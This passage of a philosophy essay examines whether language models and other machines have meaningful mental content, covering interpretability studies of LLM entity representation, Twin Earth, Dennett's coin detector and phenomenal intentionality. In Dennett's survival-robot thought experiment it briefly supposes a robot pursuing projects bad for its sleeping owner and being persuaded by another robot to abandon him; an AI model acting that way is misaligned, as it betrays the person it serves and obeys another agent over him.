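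*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) looked for files inside five models. It measured how well a model's internal states for different mentions of the same thing clustered together and apart from its states for other things, with 1 as a perfect score. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.8. In Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.3 where the text enters the network to 0.81 at the eighth layer, so the model's own processing was grouping the names. But it scored only about 0.5 for names with very little spelling in common, such as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, two names for one Spanish basketball team. The surrounding sentences may also have raised the scores, since two sentences about one team are likely to be about basketball.

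The results suggest that these models partially connect information stored under different names for the same thing, and that the connection is stronger when the names are similar. They therefore seem to have neither one file per thing nor one file per name. A person who half remembers that two names belong to the same actor may be in much the same state.

### Joining two facts

If Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, the description "Zinedine's closest friend" can also serve as a second name for Thierry. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and tested whether they could answer two-step questions, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", without writing out any steps. The models answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only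 about 1% of two-step questions when the people involved had appeared in training only in separate biographies. When the training had also included passages that combined facts about those people, the best model answered 78% of new two-step questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the models learned associations about particular people from these passages, not a general way of joining facts.

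A person can fail in a similar way. A woman may know that her dentist is her neighbour and that her neighbour is on holiday, and still turn up for her dental appointment. It seems fair to say she was thinking of him as her dentist, because she has plenty of information about him under that description. The only information Karmim's models had under "Zinedine's closest friend" was the name Thierry. They could get from the description to his name, and from his name to his birthday, but they couldn't take both steps at once, which looks like a failure of reasoning rather than a second mode of presentation.

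Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, ran something close to the substitution test inside a network. They trained the network on invented facts and found the layer where, partway through a two-step question, it had a state for the person linking the two steps. They then replaced that state with the one for the same person in a different fact. Early in training, the swap usually spoiled the answer, as if the network kept a separate file on the person for every context. Later, the network increasingly answered correctly after the swap, as if the files were merging into one. At about the same time, it began to answer new two-step questions.

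The network still failed whenever it had been trained on the second fact only by itself, not as part of a two-step question. Its lower layers identified the right person, but its upper layers hadn't learned to reason from that state. Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem by running the information through the same layers twice.

Other experiments confirm that a model can have all the information it needs and still fail to combine it. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that a network's accuracy on two-step questions rose during training and then fell, although the network could still recall both facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt contained all the facts: three people's birth years, and which other people were born in the same years. The model had to give the birth year of one of those other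 people. Guessing would have been right 33.3% of the time. The only models that did better were transformers, the kind of network behind most LLMs, with eight billion parameters, and they were right only about 50% of the time. An interpreter who found only failures like these would have no reason to conclude that the models represent things under aspects.

### The same idea in two languages

Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations in 2025 found features that responded to an idea such as smallness in English, French and Chinese. This suggests that the model has one representation of the idea, linked to words in several languages. It isn't yet evidence about aspects, because a good translation usually presents a thing in the same way as the original. Although "It is raining" and "il pleut" would normally have the same sense for Frege, *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024)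 counts different languages and paraphrases as different Fregean senses, and tests whether a model treats them as having the same reference.

In Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France, sees pictures of London and believes that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and believes that "London" is not pretty, without realising that it is the same city. One could look for something like this in an LLM by teaching it an invented fact in French and asking about it in English. If the model failed to answer correctly, it would be unclear whether it had a separate representation of the subject in English or none at all.

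A system that represents things under aspects has to connect some expressions and keep others apart. It might use the same features for "dog" and "chien" but different ones for "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" until it learned that they were the same object. Different activations for the two stars wouldn't be enough to show that the system represents them under different aspects. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that an LLM represents "play" differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". If every difference in activations were a difference of aspect, the model would represent things under a new aspect in almost every sentence.

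### Would passing the test settle the matter?

Suppose researchers teach an LLM five facts about an invented planet under one name and five others under a second name. The LLM reasons well with each set, never mixes them, and combines them as soon as it learns that both names refer to the same planet. That would be much better evidence of two modes of presentation than the reversal curse is.

Searle could reply that the aspect is still unsettled, for the reason Quine gave about rabbits. The two-file program's "Hesperus" file might be about Venus, or it might be about the stages of Venus that occur in the evening, with the "Phosphorus" file about the stages that occur in the morning. On the second interpretation, the program has one way of presenting each of two things rather than two ways of presenting one thing. Typing "Hesperus is Phosphorus" doesn't rule this interpretation out, because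 the sentence would then just mean that the stages belong to the same planet.

But we can say the same about Tom. Everything he says about the two stars, and everything a scanner could find in his brain, also fits the interpretation that he is thinking about morning and evening stages. Searle's answer, that we know in our own case that we mean rabbits, doesn't help with Tom, because we can't introspect his thoughts. So if we are still confident that Tom represents things under aspects, Quine's doubt can't be our reason for denying that the program does.

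We still have reason to be more cautious about an LLM than about Tom, who has a brain like ours and hasn't read billions of pages by people who think under aspects. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) uses the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is a hero. Replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" can make that report false, even though they are the same man. An LLM that gets this right can handle reports of what Lois thinks, but it may have learned to do so from other people's discussions of her. Its success tells us little about whether its own states have aspects. Facts about invented people and planets are a better test, because the model can't have read about what someone would miss by knowing them under only one name.

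## Is the content of any mental state intrinsic?

A program with separate files for Hesperus and Phosphorus can pass the test of aspect and still be about Venus only because people use those names. The test of intrinsic content should exclude such cases, since it requires a state's meaning to be its own. But philosophers use "intrinsic" in at least three senses, and a content can be intrinsic in one of them and not in another:

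- Underived: the state doesn't get its content from another thinker.
- Observer-independent: the state has its content whether or not anyone interprets it.
- Internal: the content depends only on what is inside the subject, so an exact physical copy of her would have a state with the same content.

Searle explains observer-independence with a bathtub. Its mass is intrinsic because it would stay the same if we all died, but the object is a bathtub only because people use it as one. He thinks the content of beliefs and desires is intrinsic in the same way as the tub's mass.

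Underived contents are usually observer-independent too, but they need not be. Suppose a woman lives alone on an island and nobody else knows she exists. On some theories, she believes whatever the best interpretation of her behavior would attribute to her. Nobody else gave her beliefs their content, since nobody else is there. Yet on these theories what she believes, unlike her weight, depends on how an interpreter would make sense of her.

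### Twin Earth

A content can also be underived without being internal. The standard example is Twin Earth, from Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Twin Earth is a distant planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers there call it "water". Putnam sets the case in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth with the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. But Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and his double's applies to XYZ, so Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

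Putnam denies that "water" covered both liquids in 1750. He argues that when we point at a glass and say "This is water", we mean that water is whatever is the same liquid as this, and science may take a long time to discover what is the same. If the glass turns out to contain gin, we take the definition back. So if a spaceship had brought Oscar a glass of XYZ in 1750, he would have called it water and been wrong, while his double would have been right about the same glass. Chemists would have needed about fifty years to discover Oscar's mistake.

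Putnam's argument is about words, but philosophers have extended it to thoughts. If Oscar's thought "That is water" is false of the glass and his double's is true, the two thoughts have different contents, even though everything inside the two men is the same. The content of Oscar's thought is therefore not internal. It is still underived, because it did not depend on anyone thinking of H₂O as such, which nobody on Earth had yet done. His thoughts are about H₂O because that is what was in the wells and rivers he dealt with.

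People are mostly water, so the two men can't be exact copies. Putnam has another example that avoids this problem. On Twin Earth, pans are made of molybdenum, which the people there call "aluminum", and only a metallurgist could tell them from ours. The two men can be exact copies even though their pans are made of different metals.

Putnam's most realistic example raises a problem for the underived sense too. He says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. Yet when he says "elm", he is talking about elms and not beeches, presumably because other people in his community can tell them apart. If so, his thoughts about elms arguably get part of their content from botanists. The botanists can't all get theirs from other people, since some of them must identify the trees by examining them.

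### Could the meanings be in the head after all?

Searle thinks Putnam is too quick to conclude that meanings aren't in the head. *Where After All Are the Meanings?*, which prefers Searle's view to Putnam's, explains that Searle appeals to contents that refer to themselves. Roughly, Oscar means by "water" whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes *this* experience, and his double means the same thing about his own experience. Both men have the same rule in their heads for what counts as water, but it picks out different liquids because their experiences have different causes, much as "I am hungry" refers to different people when different people say it.

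This may be right about some thoughts, but it makes others strangely complicated. A three-year-old who wants water is probably not thinking about what causes her experiences. The recipe also picks out H₂O only given the facts about where Oscar lives. If "content" means the recipe, it may be in his head, but if it means the conditions that make his thought true, it depends partly on what the liquid in the lake is.

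*Thoughts on Twin Earth* argues that Putnam's example loses its force if two mental acts count as the same only when they refer to the same thing. Oscar and his double would then have been in different mental states all along, so a person's mental state could still determine what she refers to. But content still wouldn't be internal, because the difference between their mental states would depend on the liquid in their lakes.

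A better reason for wanting content to be internal comes from Abstractus, a character in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue, who argues that what we represent makes a difference to us. Someone who thinks that grass is green will go on to think and do different things from someone who thinks that 2 + 2 = 4. Living on the same planet as Justin Bieber makes no such difference to anyone's mind, and it is hard to see how any relation to an outside object could. The two Oscars seem to support this, since they go about their days in exactly the same way whichever liquid they are thinking about.

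But psychology often concerns more than what two duplicates share. Putnam's example is jealousy. In the ordinary sense, a man can't be jealous of his wife's regard for a neighbour unless he has a wife and a neighbour. We could invent a kind of jealousy that a man would share with any duplicate, even one who only hallucinated a wife, but we would have little reason to say that only the invented kind was really his. The same goes for Oscar's thoughts about water. If original intentionality required internal content, he and the rest of us would lack it whenever we thought about water.

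### If all meaning were borrowed

A map of Paris gets its meaning from the people who made it and use it. Their thoughts might in turn get their content from other thinkers, but if all content were derived in this way, it would have no source. Since content exists, somebody or something must have content that is not derived. This regress argument is the natural defence of Searle's view that the meaning of language rests on a more basic intentionality in the mind.

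The argument assumes that borrowing can't go back for ever, which seems safe because there haven't always been thinkers. It also assumes that borrowing can't go round in a circle, which is less obvious. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because her suppliers will accept it, and they accept it because their employees will. The note has value even though nobody in the circle gives it value independently of the others. Similarly, people might give content to one another's words and thoughts by the way they treat them, even though none of them could have had contentful thoughts alone.

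Even then, the group as a whole would not have borrowed its content from anyone outside it. So the regress argument proves that there is a source, but the source could be a community.

Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, proposes such a view. Like Hutto, Steiner thinks that a creature without language can be directed at things around it, but that content emerges only in linguistic practices. Those practices need creatures that are already directed at things, so on this view language doesn't start from nothing. The regress argument can't settle whether Steiner is right, because it leaves open whether the first contents belonged to individuals.

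We can also know that not all content is borrowed without knowing whether the original source was conscious, alive or a single thinker. Similarly, every surviving manuscript of the *Iliad* is a copy, and there can't have been only copies, but we can't infer from this whether one poet composed the text or whether it grew over generations of singers.

The argument shows that not all content comes from other content, so the source of the first contents need not have had content already. That source may have been evolution, learning or consciousness, and neither evolution nor learning would have to be a thinker to produce them.

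### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett says that believers in original intentionality take us to be "Unmeant Meaners", much as Aristotle's God is an Unmoved Mover. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) uses a vending machine example to argue that we are not.

Daniel Dennett describes a vending machine with a device for detecting US quarters, which he calls a "two-bitser". When a quarter drops in, the device goes into a state called Q. Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and we say it has made a mistake. But nothing in its mechanism makes it a quarter detector rather than a detector of quarters and slugs. It counts as a quarter detector only because its makers and users want it to detect quarters.

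Now suppose somebody ships the two-bitser to Panama without changing anything inside it. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the coins apart. Dennett thinks that if the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device because it can detect balboas, its first acceptance of a balboa is a correct detection, and a US quarter is now a slug. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, at least until somebody sees a use for it.

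When Dennett proposed this example in a discussion, Jerry Fodor called it irrelevant, on the grounds that artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett replies that people are just more sophisticated two-bitsers. He imagines taking Jones to a planet of "schmorses", animals that only a biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe that it is a horse, or rightly believe that it is a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality think there is a fact about which state Jones is in, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks that if Jones's history and behavior fit both answers equally well, there is nothing more to discover.

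The two-bitser shows that a state's content can change without any change inside the system, as Twin Earth had already shown for people. This is evidence against the view that content is internal, but not against the view that some content is underived. Nobody decides what Jones is thinking about in the way that the franchise holder in Panama decides what the machine is for.

Dennett also argues that if our contents are derived, they may be indeterminate in the same way as the two-bitser's. But whether a content is derived and whether it is determinate are separate matters. A surveyor's mark gets its meaning entirely from surveyors, yet it can mean exactly 100 metres above sea level. A frog's state may be indeterminate between "fly" and "small dark moving thing", although nobody gave it a meaning. So even if we agree with Dennett that nothing settles what Jones believes, we need not conclude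 that the content of Jones's beliefs is derived.

Dennett's doubts about determinacy raise a problem for Putnam. Dennett imagines a tribe whose word for the explosive gas in their marshes is "glug". All the glug they have met is methane. If we show them acetylene and they call it glug too, are they wrong? Acetylene is not methane, but both are gaseous hydrocarbons. By Putnam's test, they are right only if acetylene is the same stuff as before, which depends on whether "same stuff" means the same compound or the same family of compounds. Nothing the tribe has said or done seems to settle which they meant.

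### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett's other argument concerns a much more capable machine. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way to get there is to lie in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your distant descendants to look after you. You could build the capsule into a well-supplied site, but somebody might decide to put a freeway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

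The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and compete or form alliances with other people's robots. Since you will be asleep, it has to make its own plans. It can also monitor its own states and report what it takes them to mean. It may start projects that last a century, some of which may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you and serve some other cause.

Anyone who says that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say the same of the robot, because you built it to serve your interests. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things, including us, as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's states derive their content from you because you designed it to keep you alive, then our states derive theirs from natural selection, which designed us to preserve our genes. Dennett accepts this conclusion, and holds that a shopping list in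 the head is no more intrinsically about groceries than one on paper. He says that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection.

### Does natural selection have any meaning to lend?

Searle replies that evolution has no purposes. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, quotes him as writing that apart from its causal relations, "the heart does not have any functions". In his view, when we say that the heart is for pumping blood, we pick out one of its effects because we value that effect. If he is right, our thoughts cannot derive their content from purposes in evolution.

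Dennett objects that this would make nonsense of biology. An aeroplane's wings would be for flying, because engineers intended that, but an eagle's wings would not be for anything. A biologist who called them adaptations for flight would be no closer to the truth than one who called them racks for displaying feathers.

He is right that this is hard to believe. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that respond to shapes with vertical symmetry. Dennett discusses Valentino Braitenberg's suggestion that these circuits signal that something is looking at the animal, since almost nothing in nature has this symmetry except another animal facing it. If Braitenberg is right, he has discovered something about fish rather than just told us what he values about them.

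But Searle could have allowed that eagles' wings are for flying and still denied that natural selection has any meaning to pass on. The person who designs a fuel gauge has thoughts about fuel, and the needle's content comes from those thoughts. Natural selection has no thoughts about flies, so the content of the frog's state can't come from any such thoughts. Dennett himself says that there is no representation in the process of natural selection. If so, saying that our thoughts derive from natural selection only means that natural selection produced the creatures who have them.

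In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa illustrate this distinction with cars. If nobody had invented cars, nobody would have mental images of them. This is a fact about the images' history and doesn't mean that their content comes from the inventor's intentions. Adams and Aizawa think that Dennett's earlier attack on original intentionality relies on a similar ambiguity.

### A history without a lender

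Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske are much more willing than Searle to appeal to biological functions. On teleosemantic theories like theirs, the content of the frog's state depends on what happened to earlier frogs, not on what anyone thought, so it is underived.

Dennett nevertheless counts Millikan as an ally, and quotes her remark that "The root purposing here must be unexpressed purposing". She also agrees with him that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean. Much of their disagreement here seems to be about the word "derived", which Dennett applies to content that comes from natural selection. On the narrower definition, such content is original. They may still disagree about how often the history of a state settles what it means, since Dennett insists that evolution left no user's manual.

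Dretske relied on learning more than on evolution. He told Dennett in a letter that an artifact couldn't have original intentionality at the moment of its creation but could acquire it later. Suppose the engineers give the survival robot an alarm for bulldozers. The alarm is about bulldozers because the engineers meant it to be. Over the next hundred years, the robot learns to move away whenever the ground hums in a certain way, because that hum has often come before a landslide. If the robot's state now means that a landslide is coming, it got that meaning from the robot's own experience, since no engineer ever thought about humming.

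Dennett answers that if learning can give a state its content in one lifetime, natural selection can do the same over the lifetime of a species. Dretske would have resisted this because he thought there were no innate concepts or beliefs. But the objection is an odd one for Dennett to make, because if it is right, innate states can acquire content as the robot's learned state did, without borrowing it from a thinker.

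The survival robot is therefore a good reason not to deny that a machine has thoughts merely because somebody built it, but it doesn't show that the content of our own thoughts is derived.

If content depends on history, we can't always discover it by introspection. That is an uncomfortable result, and Saul Kripke calls it "bizarre" to suggest that he has no direct access to whether he means plus or quus. But the result is milder than it sounds. When Oscar says "I am thinking about water", he is right, because his word "water" and his thought get their content from the same history. He can't tell by introspection whether water is H₂O or XYZ, but nobody thought introspection could reveal what water is made of.

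### Otto's notebook

Adams and Aizawa use the claim that some content is underived to say where the mind stops. They are arguing against Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who in 1998 described Otto, a man with a bad memory who writes down whatever he needs to know. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, as other people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook is always to hand, and Otto consults it easily and trusts it automatically, then it is part of his mind. On their view, the entry helps make it true that he believes the museum is at that address, even before he looks.

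Adams and Aizawa reply that being connected to a mind doesn't make a thing part of it. The nerves that lead to a muscle are connected to it too, but they aren't part of the muscle. They think that a process is cognitive only if it involves underived content and works by the right kind of causal principles. All the notebook contains is English, which means what it does by convention. (They don't require internal content. They are happy for a thought to get its content from causal relations with the world, so Oscar's thoughts about water would pass.)

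Clark objects that some of what goes on in our heads also gets its meaning by convention. For example, we can solve a logic problem by imagining overlapping circles, and it is only a convention that the overlap stands for the members two sets have in common. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention gives circles on paper their meaning, but a mental image of the circles might get its meaning in some other way. People need access to an item to give it a meaning by convention. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but it can't agree on what a group of neurons will mean, because nobody can pick out the right neurons. They ask whether a mental image of Abraham Lincoln could mean George Washington.

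A mental state can, in a way, have derived content. People who train their memories often use an image of a swan to stand for the number 2, because a swan is shaped like a 2. They can pick out the image by what it is an image of, so they don't need to find the neurons. But this isn't a serious problem for Adams and Aizawa, who require only that a cognitive process involve some underived content, since the image is about a swan before anyone uses it to mean 2.

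Clark puts more weight on an example about Martians, who have an extra kind of biological memory that stores exact pictures of pages they have seen. They can call up a page later and read it. Clark thinks we would count these pictures as part of a Martian's mind even before it read them, although the text in them has only conventional meaning. If so, excluding Otto's notebook would be mere prejudice in favour of things inside the skin.

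But the pictures have two contents: how the page looked and what its text means. A man with a photographic memory might see a page of Hungarian without being able to read a word of it. He would remember how the page looked, but nobody would say that he remembered what the text meant. A Martian's stored picture is likewise a memory of how a page looked, and that content could be underived. Adams and Aizawa can therefore count the picture as part of the Martian's mind without counting the meaning of the text. Otto's notebook has no such underived content, because it doesn't represent how some other page looked.

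Clark's best objection is that even if a mind must have some underived content, not every part of it must. A person can reason about the good of others without any single part of her brain being able to. When Otto reads his notebook, the system made up of Otto and the notebook has plenty of underived content, since Otto is thinking. Adams and Aizawa have given no good reason to require it of the notebook alone. We may be able to use their condition to determine whether a mind is present, but not how far it extends.

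Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, goes further and argues that the difference between derived and underived content doesn't matter to cognition at all. Adams and Aizawa concede that the two kinds of content differ only in where they come from, and Menary points to empirical research that ignores the difference. Adams and Aizawa (2010), in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition*, maintain that their view has an important theoretical role.

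The origin of a content can at least matter to what somebody does. Suppose that Otto's notebook says "Turn left at the fountain", and that while he is at home everyone else agrees to swap the words "left" and "right". The entry is now wrong by public convention, and a stranger who followed it would get lost. Otto hasn't heard about the change, so he turns the way he always has and reaches the museum. To predict where he will go, we need to know what he takes the words to mean. This is a reason to distinguish Otto's understanding of the entry from its public meaning, but it doesn't show that the notebook is outside his mind, because Clark can say that the entry belongs to Otto's memory with the meaning Otto gives it.

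## Does intrinsic content come from consciousness?

Some content must have come from a source that had no content already, and consciousness is one candidate. Philosophers who favour it start from cases like seeing a blue cup. There is something it is like to see the cup, and they hold that your experience is about a blue cup simply because of what it is like. They call this phenomenal intentionality. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, everything else that is about anything gets its aboutness at least partly from such experiences.

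Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, contrasts the phenomenal theory of intentionality with its rivals by asking when aboutness first appeared. For philosophers like Dretske and Fodor, it appeared when some creature's inner states began to track things around it. For a phenomenal theorist, it appeared with the first experience of the right sort. On either view, aboutness could then spread to things that lack the original tracking or experience, such as paintings and traffic signs.

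If the theory is right, the content of an experience is intrinsic in all three senses. It doesn't derive from another thinker or depend on an interpreter, and it is internal, provided an exact copy of your brain would have the same experiences.

### Strong, moderate and weak versions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three claims:

- Strong: every intentional state has its content purely because of what it is like to be in it.
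- Moderate: every intentional state either has its content in that way or gets it at least partly from states that do.
- Weak: some intentional states have their content in that way.

David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici are among the few who defend the strong version. Galen Strawson comes close in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, where he holds that only experiences have mental content. Kriegel (2013) says that Strawson sometimes seems committed to the strong version, and finds it more clearly in Brentano and his followers. Most defenders of the theory prefer the moderate version. They include Kriegel himself, Horgan and Tienson (2002), Brian Loar in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, and Searle, whose Connection Principle ties unconscious states to conscious ones.

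The versions differ on the sleeping man who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. On the strong version, nothing in him is about Denver until he wakes up and thinks of it. On the moderate version, his belief can be about Denver all night because of its links with his conscious thoughts. The weak version is compatible with either answer. It is also compatible with an unconscious machine having thoughts, so only the other two matter for machines.

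### Does experience present a world?

Horgan and Tienson argue mainly from introspection. When you see a red pen on a table with a red chair behind it, you see the red as the colour of the pen and the chair, and you see them as solid things at different distances from you. If you bite into an apple, its look, smoothness, crunch and taste all seem to belong to one object. Even a pain seems to be in part of the body, which is how an amputee can feel pain in a missing hand. Horgan and Tienson conclude that we can't separate what such experiences are like from what they are about.

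Charles Siewert's version of the argument connects with the test of error. Suppose it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped in front of you. The way things look to you is accurate if there is and inaccurate if there isn't. Having the experience seems enough to set this condition, without any interpreter or history of natural selection. If Siewert is right, Swampman could be wrong about what was in front of him as soon as he opened his eyes.

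Brie Gertler objects that the experience might depend on the content instead. Perhaps everyone who has this experience represents something X-shaped, but only because representing it in a certain way produces the experience. Similarly, the mercury in a thermometer rises whenever the room gets warmer, but it doesn't heat the room. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) reports a similar complaint about Horgan and Tienson, that their conclusion wouldn't follow even if experience and content always varied together. We can learn by introspection that an experience is about a pen, but it is much less clear that we can learn why in the same way.

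### Duplicates in different surroundings

Horgan and Tienson also ask us to imagine phenomenal duplicates, creatures whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their existence. If you see a picture hanging crooked, all your duplicates seem to see one too. One of them is looking at a different picture, another at a hologram, and a third is a brain in a vat whose experiences come from a computer. In each case, the experience is accurate only if a picture is hanging crooked in front of the subject. The duplicates could even have the same experience of fetching a level to check.

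Horgan and Tienson then extend the argument from perception to thought. Your duplicates accept what they seem to see, as you do, so they believe that there is a crooked picture. They also wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner and think that there is beer in the fridge. Horgan and Tienson conclude that duplicates share much of their content, however different their surroundings are.

They accept the lesson of Twin Earth, that some content depends on our surroundings. If Alfred and Bertrand look at different barns and each says "That's an old barn", whether Alfred is right depends on the age of his barn, not Bertrand's. But both remarks also share a condition, that the speaker is looking at a real barn, not a film-set front, and that it is old. On their account, experience sets this shared condition, and the surroundings determine which barn meets it. So theories that explain all content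 by causes or history leave out the basic kind.

Loar is more cautious. He imagines an isolated brain exactly like his own, and it seems to him that its thoughts would represent things in the same way as his. But he agrees that a thought's reference and truth conditions depend on the thinker's surroundings. His thoughts and the isolated brain's are alike in that they *purport* to refer to things.

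Loar's opponents reply that a thought can't purport to refer to anything without actually referring to something. Suppose a hallucinating man thinks, "That horrifying animal is coming closer." There is no animal, but he represents what he seems to see *as* an animal, so he must be able to refer to the property of being an animal. If that ability depends on dealings with real animals, an isolated brain doesn't have it. Loar denies that purporting to refer requires any successful reference. But then the isolated brain's thought might have no truth conditions. If so, it couldn't be false, and it is hard to see how it would pass the test of error. Horgan and Tienson avoid this problem by claiming that experience sets truth conditions too.

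Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, criticises both accounts and objects that our intuitions about brains in vats come from our theories. Someone who thinks content depends on causes can say that the brain thinks about signals from the computer and that its thoughts about them are often right. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, find too little reason to think that experience determines even perceptual beliefs. The thought experiment makes the theory attractive to people who already feel that the brain thinks about beaches and barns, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

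### Three kinds of hard case

Some mental states seem to have content without the right experiences to explain it. A thought about democracy or square roots may have little felt character. You believed five minutes ago that monkeys like bananas, though you weren't thinking about them. And cognitive scientists explain how we speak and reach for things in terms of representations we are never aware of. Defenders of the view that content comes from consciousness can deny that such a state has content, find an experience that gives it content, or say that it gets its content from other experiences.

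| State | It has no content, or less than we think | It has content from its own felt character | It gets content from other experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract thoughts | Mendelovici | Pitt, Strawson, Horgan and Tienson | Loar, Bourget |
| Beliefs nobody is thinking about | Strawson, Pitt, Mendelovici | nobody | Searle, Bourget, Kriegel |
| Unconscious states in cognitive science | Searle, Mendelovici | Pitt and Bourget, for some of them | Kriegel, and Bourget for some of them |

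### What is it like to think about a square root?

The case that thought has its own felt character rests on pairs of experiences. Two people hear the news in French, but only one knows the language. Both hear the same sounds, but Strawson thinks only one has the experience of understanding them. Horgan and Tienson give the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which may be about relatives who visit or about going to see them. Hearing it one way is different from hearing it the other way, even if the sounds don't change.

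Critics reply that the difference may lie in the images that come with the words, such as an aunt on the sofa or a long drive. Mendelovici offers a case meant to exclude this explanation. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, but both look like circles. Suppose someone mistakenly calls a chiliagon a "megagon". When she thinks about a chiliagon and you think about a megagon, you both have the same word and much the same picture in mind, but your thoughts have different contents. If the thoughts still differ in what it is like to have them, images can't be the reason.

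It isn't obvious that thoughts with different contents feel different. Mendelovici herself thinks the felt character of thoughts is too thin to account for everything we say they are about. In a small experiment on himself, Wilson thought that George Bush was President and had images of a televised speech. After a break he had the same thought, but with nothing distinctly Bush-like in his experience. Someone who holds that content comes from consciousness can reply that different experiences may carry the same content, but this helps only if Wilson had some suitable experience the second time.

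Pitt argues instead from self-knowledge. We can usually tell straight away what we are thinking, and he holds that we could do this only if thoughts with different contents felt different. Joseph Levine replies that we may form true beliefs about our thoughts without inferring them from a feeling or anything else.

The disagreement matters for a puzzle that comes from Quine, about what makes a thought about rabbits rather than collections of undetached rabbit parts. Horgan and Tienson say that we can tell by introspection which we are thinking about, because the two thoughts feel different. Some defenders of this view add that no physical facts could settle which it is, so only consciousness can. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, anyone who holds both that content is determinate and that physical facts don't determine it has to accept that consciousness isn't physical. A physicalist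 can't use that argument, because if the feeling of thinking about rabbits is a brain state, then some physical facts do settle what the thought is about.

On Loar's view, a thought about democracy gets much of its content from its connections with other thoughts, in a network that eventually leads back to perception, so he doesn't need a special feeling for each thought. This seems the most plausible account of how we think about chiliagons, which we distinguish from megagons by what we know about them and not by how they look. But it means that abstract thoughts are distinguished from one another mostly by their inferential roles, and an unconscious system could have states with the same roles. Loar denies that such a system would have content because he thinks roles alone are "too blank" to be content as we know it from our own thinking. People who don't share that impression will wonder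 what consciousness adds to the roles.

### Beliefs and processes outside awareness

Strawson imagines someone saying that Moira, who is dreamlessly asleep, is aware of your existence. He accepts that this is natural to say, but takes it to mean only that she is disposed to have certain experiences. On his view, she isn't in any state with mental content while she sleeps. Searle would agree that she has this disposition but would call it a belief with content. Much of this disagreement is about what to count as an intentional state.

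Christopher Peacocke gives a harder case. Whenever the question comes up, a man sincerely thinks that women are as capable as men, but he treats them as if they weren't. We would naturally say that he has an unconscious sexist belief. But if a belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it tends to produce, he seems to have only the belief he professes.

Kriegel's natural answer is his view that an unconscious state means whatever an ideal interpreter would take it to mean. This interpreter is perfectly rational, knows everything else about the world, including how the man behaves, and would presumably conclude that he is sexist. But then the content of the man's unconscious belief depends on how somebody else would interpret him, so it is no longer observer-independent, even if nobody ever actually interprets him.

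The unconscious states in cognitive science, such as the visual states that guide your hand to a cup, raise fewer new difficulties. Like Searle, Mendelovici denies that such states have content, but she sees no conflict with cognitive science, because scientists can go on describing them as if they represented things. Both sides agree about what the states do and which objects they track. Pitt and Bourget suggest that some of these states may be experiences that we aren't aware of having. This would save the theory from counterexamples, but it would be hard to test, since the usual evidence that someone has an experience is her report of it.

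### The copyist who can't read

Even if all content came from experience, a conscious machine might not understand its own words. Roman Krzanowski argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that consciousness alone would not give an LLM meaning. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copyist is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but the result means nothing to him, even though an Egyptologist could read it. So consciousness and purposeful action together aren't enough for someone to mean anything by the signs he produces.

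Krzanowski thinks the copyist lacks a commitment to the truth of what he has written. An LLM likewise produces text that people can understand, and Krzanowski argues that making it conscious wouldn't give it that commitment. He doesn't try to settle whether LLMs are conscious, and he allows that it is logically possible for the required norms to emerge in a system with a sufficiently complex organisation.

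The example doesn't refute the phenomenal intentionality theory, because nobody who defends the theory thinks that a conscious person understands every mark she makes. The theory concerns what the copyist's experiences are about. He sees a sign shaped like an owl, notices that the ink is wet and believes that his owl matches the original. If he has left out a leg, his belief is false, whether or not an Egyptologist ever looks at the copy. But he doesn't have the experience of understanding the inscription, which a priest in ancient Egypt who copied the same signs would have had. The two copyists differ in the same way as the two people listening to the news in French, so the example fits the theory quite well.

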